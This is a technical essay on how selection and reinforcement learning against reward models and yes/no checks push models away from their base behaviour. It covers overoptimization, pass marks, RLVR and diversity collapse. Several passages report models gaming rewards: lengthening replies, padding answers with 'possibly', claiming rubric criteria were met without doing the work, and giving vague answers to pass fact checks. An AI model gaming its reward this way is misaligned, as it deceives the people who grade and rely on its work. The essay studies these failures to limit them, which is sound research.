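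Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are models trained to predict human ratings. The scores mostly looked close to normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that would get an extreme score from the larger model. Using the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats but raise the average score by less than 0.03. A light-tailed score suggests light-tailed errors, though it doesn't prove them.

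Even light-tailed errors don't guarantee that a long search will find outputs of high value, because the errors may depend on value. In one of their examples, value is normally distributed. The score is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average value, where it has a normal error with twice the standard deviation of value. The error averages zero at every level of value, but nearly all the highest scores belong to outputs in this middle range, so a long search never gets more than about one standard deviation above average value.

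### Measurements of overoptimization

The best-known measurement of this decline is from 2022, on models of the GPT-3 generation. Asking people to judge thousands of answers is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict those labels. They then ran best-of-n with one of the trained models and graded the winners with the 6-billion-parameter model. As n increased, the grade rose and then fell, while the trained model's score kept rising. They call this overoptimization.

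For best-of-n, the gain in grade followed the formula d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and still held when later tested up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their grades declined later. The size of the generator hardly affected where the peak came.

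Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because true value would then always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to outputs unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores well past the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues, whose own reward models looked light-tailed, suspect that error and value are dependent, though they allow that the 2022 models may have had heavier tails.

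Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the data behind the score. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, their reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. They varied the number of comparisons used in training, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score that best-of-n reached, at whichever n was best, grew roughly with the square root of log M. (For the smallest reward model, log M itself fitted about as well.)

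One theory assumes that true values are normally distributed. Under it, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the KL budget or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the score. Optimizing far beyond log M nats therefore adds no gain and risks overoptimization. This gives a stopping point, but it depends on how much data went into the score and rises only slowly as data is added. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons under this theory.

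### Putting a ceiling on a graded score

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows, without assuming anything about tails or independence, that best-of-n can get worse as n grows. Suppose the score's average squared error over the base distribution is ε². Best-of-n makes each output at most n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the average squared error among the winners can be as large as nε², and a typical error as large as ε√n. The paper constructs cases where the loss in true value grows at about this rate. But if n is too small, the batch may contain no good answer.

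Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n's worst-case loss shrinks only like ε^(2/3), where ε is the score's error, while the best possible method's would shrink like ε. If the score's error fell 1,000-fold, best-of-n's worst-case loss would fall only about 100-fold. The best n also depends on quantities that the user may not know and that can vary between prompts.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on chi-squared divergence. The exponential weight then becomes a straight line cut off at zero:

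$$\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\text{score}(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For scores between 0 and 1, no density ratio can exceed 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1 that is 11, where the exponential weights allowed 22,000. The algorithm draws n outputs to estimate λ, and then accepts or rejects outputs with probabilities proportional to their weights. Additional draws bring the result closer to this fixed target instead of pushing it further from the base, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

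Applied to a check, the formula gives exactly the filtered distribution whenever β is at most p, with λ equal to 1 − β/p.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems, using Microsoft's small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 draws per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with taking a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, a change within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Whether a long best-of-n search raised or lowered accuracy thus depended heavily on the quality of the score.

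They suspect that best-of-n did so well because the answers were simply right or wrong. The ideal target is then a filtered distribution in which every correct answer has the same density ratio. Their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal in this case, given a well-chosen n.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much caution is worthwhile. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that it depends on the prompt. Its method estimates the shape of the upper tail of the scores for each prompt and moves between a greedy rule and a pessimistic one accordingly. It did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks. The method favors pessimism when the tail is heavy, but since the scores are bounded, "heavy" here means that many outputs score close to the maximum, not that errors can be enormous.

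Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often the chosen output beats a fresh draw from the base model. They prove that best-of-n is optimal by this measure if n is well chosen, but when n is too large, it still selects outputs that the score overrates. Their alternative penalizes any probability that the new distribution gives an output beyond M times its base probability, where the user sets M. They prove that this method's performance doesn't decay as n grows, and that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse by the same measure. Both their method and the pessimistic method give a graded score something like the ceiling of a check, but someone has to choose M or β separately from the score. With a check, the ceiling of 1/p follows from the standard and the generator's chance, p, of meeting it.

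## Turning a graded score into a pass mark

A company that has only a rating can still choose a pass mark and accept the first draft that reaches it. If a fraction p of drafts pass, this makes no draft more than 1/p times likelier. A higher mark lowers p, so this ceiling protects the company less. If one draft in 1,000 passes, filtering makes each passing draft 1,000 times likelier, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 uses as many drafts as filtering does on average and has the same largest density ratio, but its KL divergence is 5.9 nats, so the pass mark selects slightly harder.

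The mark also does worse on the date task, where one draft in 1,000 is leaky and gets a top rating. Best-of-1,000 returns a leaky draft 63% of the time, while a mark that only leaky drafts can reach returns one every time. If the company lowers the mark so that the top tenth of drafts pass, the risk falls to 1% and stays there unless someone moves the mark.

### Choosing the mark

A pass mark of 80 out of 100 doesn't determine p, the probability that a draft passes. Half the drafts might reach that mark on an easy task and one in 10,000 on a hard one. To control p directly, the company can rate 1,000 trial drafts and use the 100th-highest rating as the mark. About 95% of the time, p will then be between 8% and 12%. Using the highest rating instead makes p much less predictable. One time in 20, fewer than one draft in 20,000 will reach the resulting mark.

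A pass mark also doesn't distinguish among the drafts that reach it, so one that barely passes gains as much probability as the best. This explains the lower win rate per nat that Beirami and colleagues found for thresholds. At a divergence of about 2.3 nats, best-of-26 wins 96.3% of the time, against 95% for a pass mark that only the top tenth of drafts reach. When the divergence is large, best-of-n loses about three quarters as often as a threshold with the same divergence. But best-of-26 uses 26 drafts, compared with an average of ten for the pass mark, and it can make a draft 26 times likelier, compared with ten times for the pass mark. Beirami and colleagues conclude that thresholds raise the reward more for a given amount of computing, and they suggest combining the two methods.

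### Raising the mark after each success

Suppose the company accepts a draft rated 86 and then requires the next one to beat 86. If it keeps raising the pass mark this way, it makes only yes/no checks but always holds the best draft it has seen so far, which is what best-of-n returns.

Each success multiplies the pass probability p by a random fraction, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so log(1/p) grows by one nat on average. If the company starts with a mark that admits the top tenth and raises it ten times, it will end up at about 12.3 nats, where the ceiling on the density ratio is about 220,000. A team can do this without intending to, by tightening its standard whenever the old one becomes easy to meet. Simon's satisficer adjusts its standard in the same way.

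With a fixed generator, the long waits between successes would slow the company down. The **cross-entropy method**, a standard search algorithm, avoids the waits by changing the generator. *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020) describes the basic loop:

1. Draw a sample of options from the current distribution.
2. Score them and keep a fixed number of the best, called the elite.
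3. Refit the distribution to the elite, so that it produces more options like them.
4. Start again from the new distribution.

The elite's lowest score acts as a pass mark, and it rises as the distribution improves. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), which uses the method to look for rare failures of self-driving systems, the elite is usually between 1% and 20% of the options drawn. Suppose the company draws 1,000 options per round and keeps 100. If each refit reproduced the elite's distribution perfectly, six rounds would leave the top millionth of the original distribution. The company would have drawn 6,000 options to reach a density ratio of a million and a divergence of 13.8 nats, with each round adding 2.3 nats.

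Real refits are imperfect, which can make the selection wasteful as well as strong. Suppose the options are numbers, each number is its own score, and the distribution starts as a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fitting a new bell curve to the top tenth moves the mean to 1.75 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.41. The next round gives 2.48 and 0.17. The mean never passes 2.98, but the standard deviation keeps shrinking by the same factor. This adds about 0.9 nats to the divergence per round, so the divergence grows without limit even after the score has almost stopped improving.

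Fixing the final mark in advance restores the limit. Statisticians also use the cross-entropy method to estimate the probability of very rare events, and there they start with a target level. The procedure in *Efficiently estimating small p-values in permutation tests* (2016) raises the mark each round but never above the target. It also reweights the samples to undo the effect of earlier rounds, so each round approximates the original distribution conditioned on reaching the current mark. The last round approximates the filtered distribution for the target, whose divergence is log(1/p) regardless of the number of rounds.

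### What a high mark rewards when results are noisy

*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) showed that using a rising mark can also optimize for the wrong goal. When an option's score varies between trials, keeping the top share of results finds the option with the best score at a certain quantile, such as the level it exceeds one time in ten, rather than the option with the best average.

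For example, suppose a company is choosing between two trading programs. Program A earns 0.7 on every trial. Program B earns 1 on one trial in five and nothing on the rest. If the company tries both equally often, the trials where B earns 1 make up the top tenth of the results. Keeping only the top tenth leaves only B after one round, and average earnings fall from 0.45 to 0.2. Goschin and colleagues proposed a variant, Proportional CE, that optimizes the average, and found that it can improve solutions in noisy environments.

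Russo describes a way to turn a score between 0 and 1 into a yes/no result without changing the goal. Each trial passes with a probability equal to its score, so program A passes 70% of the time and program B 20% of the time. Keeping only the trials that pass raises A's share of the trials from 50% to 78% and average earnings from 0.45 to 0.59. Since the average pass rate equals the average score, Russo's guarantee that imitating successes never makes a policy worse applies to the original score.

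A pass mark is a substitute for this coin, and Russo's Proposition 7.1 gives its effect exactly. Let q be an option's average score, which is also its pass rate with the coin, and let q̃ be its pass rate with the mark. Keeping the trials that reach the mark multiplies each option's probability by q̃ divided by the average of q̃. The average score therefore changes by the covariance of q and q̃, divided by the average of q̃. Dividing this by the gain from the coin gives

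$$\frac{\text{gain with the mark}}{\text{gain with the coin}}=\frac{\operatorname{sd}(\tilde q)/\operatorname{mean}(\tilde q)}{\operatorname{sd}(q)/\operatorname{mean}(q)}\times\operatorname{corr}(q,\tilde q).$$

The first factor compares how sharply the two criteria discriminate between options, relative to their average pass rates. The second is the correlation between the mark's pass rates and true quality. For the trading programs, a mark at 0.9 discriminates 1.8 times as sharply as the coin, but the correlation is −1 because only the worse program passes. The company therefore loses 1.8 times what it would have gained with the coin. Russo proves the same relation for each step of a multi-step task.

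Russo's illustration has 100 options, called "arms" after the levers of slot machines. Ninety-nine moderate arms have an average reward of 0.5, but their rewards cluster near 0 and 1, more strongly for some arms than for others. One special arm has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that average. At first, the player picks every arm equally often. The table shows one round of keeping successes. For simplicity, it gives all the moderate arms the same volatility, taken from the middle of Russo's range.

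| What counts as success | Special arm's pass rate | Moderate arm's pass rate | Special arm's share afterwards | Average payment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (no selection) | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Weighted coin | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

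A mark of 0.8 gains 2.6 times as much as the coin, because the special arm nearly always reaches it and the moderate arms usually don't. Above about 0.97, the moderate arms pass more often than the special one, so selection does harm. In Russo's full version, very high marks also favor the most volatile moderate arms, which have the best chance of an extreme reward.

Even with a pass mark of 0.99, about 6% of all trials pass, so selection can make an arm at most about 16 times more likely. The average payment still falls because the criterion is bad, and a low density ratio only limits how much damage a bad criterion can do.

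### Experiments with coarse and continuous rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each and shifts towards the kinds that were rewarded more. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015) compared coarse rewards with a continuous one by training a model on five simple tasks under three schemes: 1 or 0 for a right or wrong prediction, a few intermediate values for near misses, or the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The continuous reward carries the most information, but training seemed harder with it. The paper suggests that this was because a continuous reward keeps changing as the model learns, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

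More recent experiments have tested whether coarse rewards are harder to exploit. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot for empathetic conversation, a task with no answer key. One of its reward models picked the preferred reply in 98% of test cases, but when used for training, it favored longer replies, and the chatbot's replies quickly grew to the maximum length allowed. Rewarding each reply by the estimated probability that it beat a fixed reference reply delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. In the paper's training curves, a plain yes/no reward did better than this probability and delayed the exploitation, though the paper doesn't claim that it removed the problem.

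The same project also shows a yes/no reward failing. A second judge, 91% accurate on test examples, decided whether each reply sounded like a person. When this judge saw the reply without the conversation before it, the chatbot learned to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that continuous rewards invite exploitation because they assign different scores to equally good answers. For example, a model asked to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019 could correctly answer Novak Djokovic (men's singles) or Robert Farah (men's doubles). One popular reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which put Farah slightly below Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year. A model in training can learn whatever causes such differences, even though they are unrelated to correctness.

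They separate two abilities that the usual accuracy tests combine. Discriminative ability is how often a better answer gets a clearly higher score, and specificity is how often equally good answers get roughly equal scores. In their simplest theoretical model, each answer is good or bad, and the score adds evenly spread noise just too small to rank a bad answer above a good one. The average of the two abilities then never exceeds 5/6, however large a score difference one chooses to ignore. A pass mark halfway between the two groups raises both abilities to 100%.

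Finding that halfway point is the hard part. Putting the mark at the median score lowered one reward model's discriminative ability from 99% to 68%, while raising its specificity from 42% to 60%. The paper's method instead estimates how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times with small random parts switched off. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close and rewards each group by its rank. With this method, the same reward model had a discriminative ability of 97% and a specificity of 53%.

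To test the effect on training, they built reward models from a mixture of preferences for following instructions correctly and for hedging words such as "possibly". When hedging preferences made up 20% of the data, training on the raw score produced answers stuffed with "possibly" and made the model worse at its task. Training on the grouped score settled on a sensible answer. Across four existing reward models, three benchmarks and two KL penalty strengths, grouping improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation and worsened none by that much.

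That measure is lenient with three runs per setting. In one case, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4, but this didn't count as worse because one failed run had pushed the standard deviation to 28.3. All the training runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The groups are ranked afresh within each batch of answers, so the score needed to reach the top group rises as the model improves. The experiment supports ignoring small score differences, but its rewards don't use a fixed pass mark, so the ceiling of 1/p doesn't apply.

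*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed standard to train language models to make fewer false statements. For each answer, the system retrieves relevant documents and uses another model to check whether the answer contradicts any of them. The reward is 1 if the check finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The paper compares this with VeriScore, a continuous reward equal to the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of the model's answers to instructions.

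| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Yes/no contradiction check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

With the continuous reward, the model learned to prefer vague, obviously true statements and to add correct but irrelevant facts. With the yes/no check, biographies shrank from an average of 30 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. In short answers, the model learned to say "I don't know" more often, which passes the check.

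When the same judge rated answers from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes/no verdict, the model exploited the judge's preference for certain styles, which counts in favor of yes/no rewards. But a yes/no reward based on the share of supported claims, with a pass mark of 0.5, still reduced the quality of answers, so the format alone doesn't explain the good results. Chen and colleagues attribute them to combining a yes/no reward with judging each response as a whole.

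Their check also depended on the KL penalty. With a weak penalty, the model produced short, uninformative answers that contained little to contradict. A stronger penalty prevented this. Unlike filtering, training can lead the model to pass every time by giving such answers.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

The main cost of a yes/no reward is that it often teaches nothing. Chen and colleagues used a common training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Answer i has reward rᵢ and receives a training signal of

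$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}.$$

If every answer in a group passes or every answer fails, each reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. If each answer passes with probability p, the chance of this happening in a group of eight is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 92% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. When p is 0.001, more than 99% of groups provide no signal, and the model may never begin to learn.

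The lack of a training signal when every answer passes matters less, since the reward then stops changing the model once it meets the standard. A continuous score almost always produces a signal. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, eight answers whose scores differ by thousandths of a point produce a signal as strong as eight whose scores differ by whole points. When the answers are equally good, all of that signal comes from the kind of meaningless difference that Viswanathan and colleagues found.

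Graded rewards can also stop distinguishing between answers if they have a maximum. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models trained on a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a judge applies to each answer. Late in one training run, all eight answers earned full credit for 41.2% of prompts. Many of these answers were flawed, because the model had learned to claim that it met the criteria without giving the explanation they required.

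When every attempt fails, the usual remedy is partial credit. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs that went wrong, recommends it for rewards stuck at zero. Once the model starts exploiting a reward with several parts, the paper recommends making the extra credit depend on correctness.

For the date function, the company could reward the number of tests passed, so a draft that passes 31 of the 40 earns more than one that passes 12. This keeps the ceiling, because drafts that pass all 40 tie for the top score. A long search for the highest count therefore ends at the same filtered distribution as the yes/no check.

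Intermediate grades also help people notice when a reward is going wrong. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, points out that a model's scores can all move towards or away from the pass mark without crossing it, which leaves every verdict unchanged. In tests where a judge applied seven criteria to mathematics and science answers, Cole artificially stretched the scores on one criterion at a time. None of the 14 changes was detected from the pass/fail verdicts. With a third grade for partly met criteria, a statistical test on 1,024 answers would detect a 1.5-fold stretch at least 96.5% of the time.

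Cole made these changes deliberately, and searches for a perfectly hidden one in ordinary training found none. The statistical model behind the test also failed on a set of medical questions. Cole recommends keeping at least three grades, but adds that even a continuous score doesn't separate real improvement from flattery that raises the scores on every criterion in the right proportions. Detecting such flattery requires evidence from outside the judge, such as known correct answers.

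## Using the check as a training reward

Unlike filtering, training on the check's results changes the generator. The usual method is **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, in which an automatic check supplies the reward, usually 1 or 0. If training ended at the filtered distribution, the limit of 1/p would also apply to the trained model. Some training methods are designed to reach that distribution, but the most common form of RLVR is not.

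### Training towards the filtered distribution

The simplest method is to collect drafts from the base model, discard the failures and fine-tune the model to predict the rest. If π is the trained model's output distribution, its average prediction loss is

$$-\sum_y Q(y)\log\pi(y)=H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where H(Q), the entropy of the filtered distribution, doesn't depend on the model. The loss is therefore lowest when π equals Q, and the trained model then diverges from the base by log(1/p), as the filter does.

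Real fine-tuning stops a little short of this minimum. Russo proves that for text generation, an excess loss of Δ nats changes the success rate by at most √(Δ/2), so an excess of 0.01 nats lowers it by at most 7 percentage points. The limit on harm is easier to break. In the database script example, one base draft in a million wipes the backups. A model that matched the filtered distribution 99% of the time and wiped the backups the other 1% would have an excess loss of only 0.01 nats, but would wipe them 10,000 times as often as the base model. Nothing in the training data teaches the model to do this, but a low loss doesn't rule it out.

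The other method is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β per nat. As with a graded score, the best possible policy, Q_β, weights the base probabilities exponentially, here by e^(v(y)/β), and a line of algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,Q_\beta).$$

The rescaling constant Z doesn't depend on π, so raising the penalized reward is the same as bringing π closer to Q_β. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues made this argument in 2022. Kruszewski and colleagues reproduce it and add a proof that Q_β approaches the filtered distribution as β falls to zero.

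For the date function, with p = 0.1, Q_β passes 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1. On a task where one draft in a million passes, it passes only about 2% of the time at the same β. Always passing that task would incur a penalty of at least 1.38 points of reward (13.8 nats times β) for a gain of less than one point. The penalty therefore also caps the density ratio at e^(1/β), even when 1/p is much larger.

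Lowering β brings the target closer to the filtered distribution, but it also reduces the penalty for straying from that target. Suppose training drifts towards always returning a single one-in-a-billion date function, whose KL divergence from the original model is 18.4 nats higher than that of filtering. At β = 0.1 the extra penalty is 1.84 points, more than the whole reward for passing, so the drift lowers the total score. At β = 0.001 it is only 0.018 points, less than the reward lost by failing 2% of the time. As Kruszewski and colleagues point out, the reward increasingly dominates the training signal as β shrinks, and answers can disappear even though the target still contains them.

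### Without a penalty, any passing policy will do

Developers often set β to zero, as Kruszewski and colleagues did by default in their experiments. The objective is then the probability of passing. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that every policy that always passes maximizes this objective, including one that gives the same output every time. A policy that always passes still diverges from the base by at least log(1/p), but the objective no longer sets an upper limit on that divergence.

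Which passing policy the model ends up with then depends on the training process. Lochab and colleagues describe how that process favors answers that are already common. GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, can only reinforce answers that it samples. In a batch of eight, a solution with a probability of 30% appears 2.4 times on average and one with a probability of 3% appears 0.24 times, so the first gets about ten times as much reinforcement. For two passing solutions with current probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change per update in the logarithm of their ratio is

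$$\eta\,A^{+}K\,(\pi_1-\pi_2),$$

where η is the learning rate, K is the batch size and A⁺ is the training signal that each passing answer receives. The change is positive whenever the first solution is more common, and it grows with the gap between them. A solution that falls to a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of batches, so it has little chance of recovering.

Suppose a model produces solution A 30% of the time and solution B 10% of the time, both of which pass, and fails the other 60% of the time. Filtering would keep A three times as common as B. Suppose we instead train the model in very small steps, adjusting one number for each of the three outcomes according to its exact average effect on the pass rate. A would be eight times as common as B when the pass rate reaches 90% and 24 times as common at 99%, and B's probability would approach zero if training continued indefinitely.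 At the 99% pass rate, A would be 3.2 times as likely as it was at the start, whereas filtering could make it at most 2.5 times as likely.

Random sampling can start the same process without any initial difference between the answers. In a small simulation, Lochab and colleagues gave three correct answers the same starting probability. GRPO amplified whichever one happened to appear most often, until the model converged on an arbitrary one of the three.

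This differs from the result for fine-tuning because the two methods use different samples after the first step. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, makes sampled outputs more likely in proportion to their reward. Russo proves that its average update on a yes/no reward points in exactly the same direction as the first fine-tuning step on passing samples. After that, fine-tuning keeps using samples from the original model, so later steps can correct an early shift in the proportions. REINFORCE draws new samples from the updated model after every step, so each shift becomes part of the next target. Russo therefore describes REINFORCE as the incremental form of imitating successes.

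Losing variety doesn't necessarily make a model more harmful. One in a hundred passing date functions copies customers' input into a readable log, so with a filter, about 1% of customers would get a leaky function. If training settled on a single draft, with odds equal to the filtered proportions, there would be a 99% chance that no customer got a leaky function and a 1% chance that they all did. The average risk is the same, but the failures happen together. Training favors common solutions, which should lower that 1% chance unless leaky drafts pass more often than others.

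### Lost variety in mathematical reasoning

Kruszewski and colleagues measured the loss of variety using Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, and a set of 10,000 problems, and held out 200 of the problems for testing. A proof earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

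GRPO without a KL penalty greatly improved pass@1, but the original model caught up at 16 attempts and solved more problems at 256. To see how this can happen, suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model's expected score rises from 10% with one attempt to 81% with 16, overtaking the second model, whose score stays at 60%.

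GRPO had a similar effect on individual problems. It turned many problems of medium difficulty, which the original model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, into easy ones. But for some other problems that the original model could solve, the trained model found no proof in the same number of attempts. A run with a strong penalty (β = 0.1) improved on fewer problems, but there were only three that it could no longer solve.

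Kruszewski and colleagues blame the way training measures the model's distance from the target. The penalized reward minimizes the divergence D(π‖Q_β), which heavily penalizes producing outputs that the target excludes but barely penalizes dropping some that it includes. The reverse divergence, D(Q‖π), penalizes dropped outputs. They propose a method that moves between the two divergences by changing a setting, α. At α = 0.25, nearer the second divergence, their method had the best pass@256 of all those they compared. At α = 0.999, it was about as accurate as GRPO on a single attempt and generally covered more problems. Low α increases coverage, but the model fails the check more often. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one kind of task.

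They also compared 16 proofs of a single problem from each model. The GRPO-trained model's proofs were all identical, and the original model had already given that text a high average probability per token. A per-token average can hide a large change in the probability of the whole proof. If a proof has 200 tokens and the original model gives each one a probability of 95%, the whole proof has a probability of about one in 28,000. Returning it every time makes that exact text about 28,000 times likelier, although the original model may already have used the same general approach often.

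The loss continues after accuracy has stopped improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through a standard set of mathematics problems. After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on a separate test set stayed at about 72%. The table shows averages for two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

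| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The researchers call this overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't noticeably improve pass@256, and it still concentrates probability on favored answers. By this measure, only problems with no successes in eight attempts leave room for improvement. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues restricted training to those problems, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Because every sampled attempt at these problems had failed, the updates could only make failed answers less likely.

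They also dispute a common reading of the decline in pass@256, shared by Kruszewski and colleagues, that RLVR teaches no new reasoning and only reweights what the base model could already do. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others became unsolvable. A falling total can therefore hide real gains. But failing 256 times doesn't show that the base model could never succeed. If it would have succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, a filter would eventually have found the solution too, using 6.9 nats of selection.

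Lochab and colleagues propose restoring variety by making all correct solutions equally likely. In tests of three models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on five mathematics benchmarks, their method improved performance over many attempts while keeping single-attempt accuracy competitive. The largest gain was 10 percentage points in pass@64 on a set of competition problems.

But making all correct solutions equally likely could be less safe than filtering. Suppose a task has 1,000 correct solutions, and one of them has a base probability of one in a billion. If p is 0.1, filtering makes that solution ten times as likely, while equal probabilities make it a million times as likely. An unusual proof does no damage if the checker accepts it, but an unusual program that passes may disable a security system. Lochab and colleagues also mention a method called LAD, which tries to preserve the previous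 policy's proportions among correct answers. This is closer to what the limit of 1/p requires.

### Evidence that training stays close to the base

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model less than people might expect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers from an outside source. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up objects. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a yes/no reward and no KL penalty.

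Both methods could learn the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning damaged the models' earlier skills much more. To look for the cause, the researchers built a smaller test with handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. Across both training methods, the divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task predicted how much the network forgot, with an R² of 0.96. For the language models, R² was 0.71.

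They then worked out the perfectly accurate labeling closest to the original network and fine-tuned on it. This labeling is the filtered distribution, by the earlier proof for methods that always pass. After this training, the network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning with an unpenalized yes/no reward left the network nearer the base than ordinary fine-tuning did, but not as near as the filtered distribution is.

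This is compatible with the collapse that Lochab and colleagues describe, because a model can lose most of its variety and still stay fairly close to the base if it settles on something it already did often. In the example with solutions A and B, filtering moves the model 0.9 nats from the base, and training it until it always returns A moves it 1.2 nats. Imitating an outside solution with a base probability of one in a billion moves it 20.7 nats.

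The results of Shenfeld and colleagues can't be converted directly into the limit for filtering, because their forgetting law uses the divergence of the base model from the trained model. This divergence is large when the trained model stops doing something the base model did often. It is infinite for a perfect filter, which removes every failure. Neither direction of the divergence limits how much more likely a rare harmful output can become.

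*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces the advantage to training on the model's own current outputs. In a simulation with one peak of probability for an old skill and another for a new one, minimizing the divergence of the model from the target moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact. Minimizing the divergence of the target from the model, which preserves variety among correct proofs, eroded the old skill. The first objective's tendency to ignore parts of the target can thus protect a model's other abilities while narrowing its answers to the task at hand.

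In the paper's experiments with language models, samples from the initial model alone were not enough to prevent forgetting, but drawing fresh samples at the start of each epoch could reduce it substantially. This seems to conflict with the success of the filtered labels in the digit test. The results may differ because a limited set of samples, reused many times, is a poor substitute for an exact distribution.

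### When success depends on luck

Russo's analysis gives another reason to expect restraint. It compares imitating successes with trust-region methods, which look for the largest improvement available within a fixed distance of the current policy. Imitating successes solves a problem of this kind exactly, with distance measured by chi-squared divergence. Nobody has to choose the size of the region, because the success rates of the available actions determine it. For a single choice, if q is an action's success rate,

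$$\text{relative gain}=\chi^2=\left(\frac{\operatorname{sd}(q)}{\operatorname{mean}(q)}\right)^2.$$

For the two trading programs, whose success rates have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula gives 0.31, which matches the relative rise in average earnings from 0.45 to 0.59. For a check on finished texts, every q is 1 or 0, and the formula gives 1/p − 1, the filter's chi-squared divergence. A policy that imitates successes therefore moves only as much as it improves. Russo suggests measuring this movement as a warning sign, because little movement means little improvement, and the measurement requires only the two models' probabilities and no new attempts.

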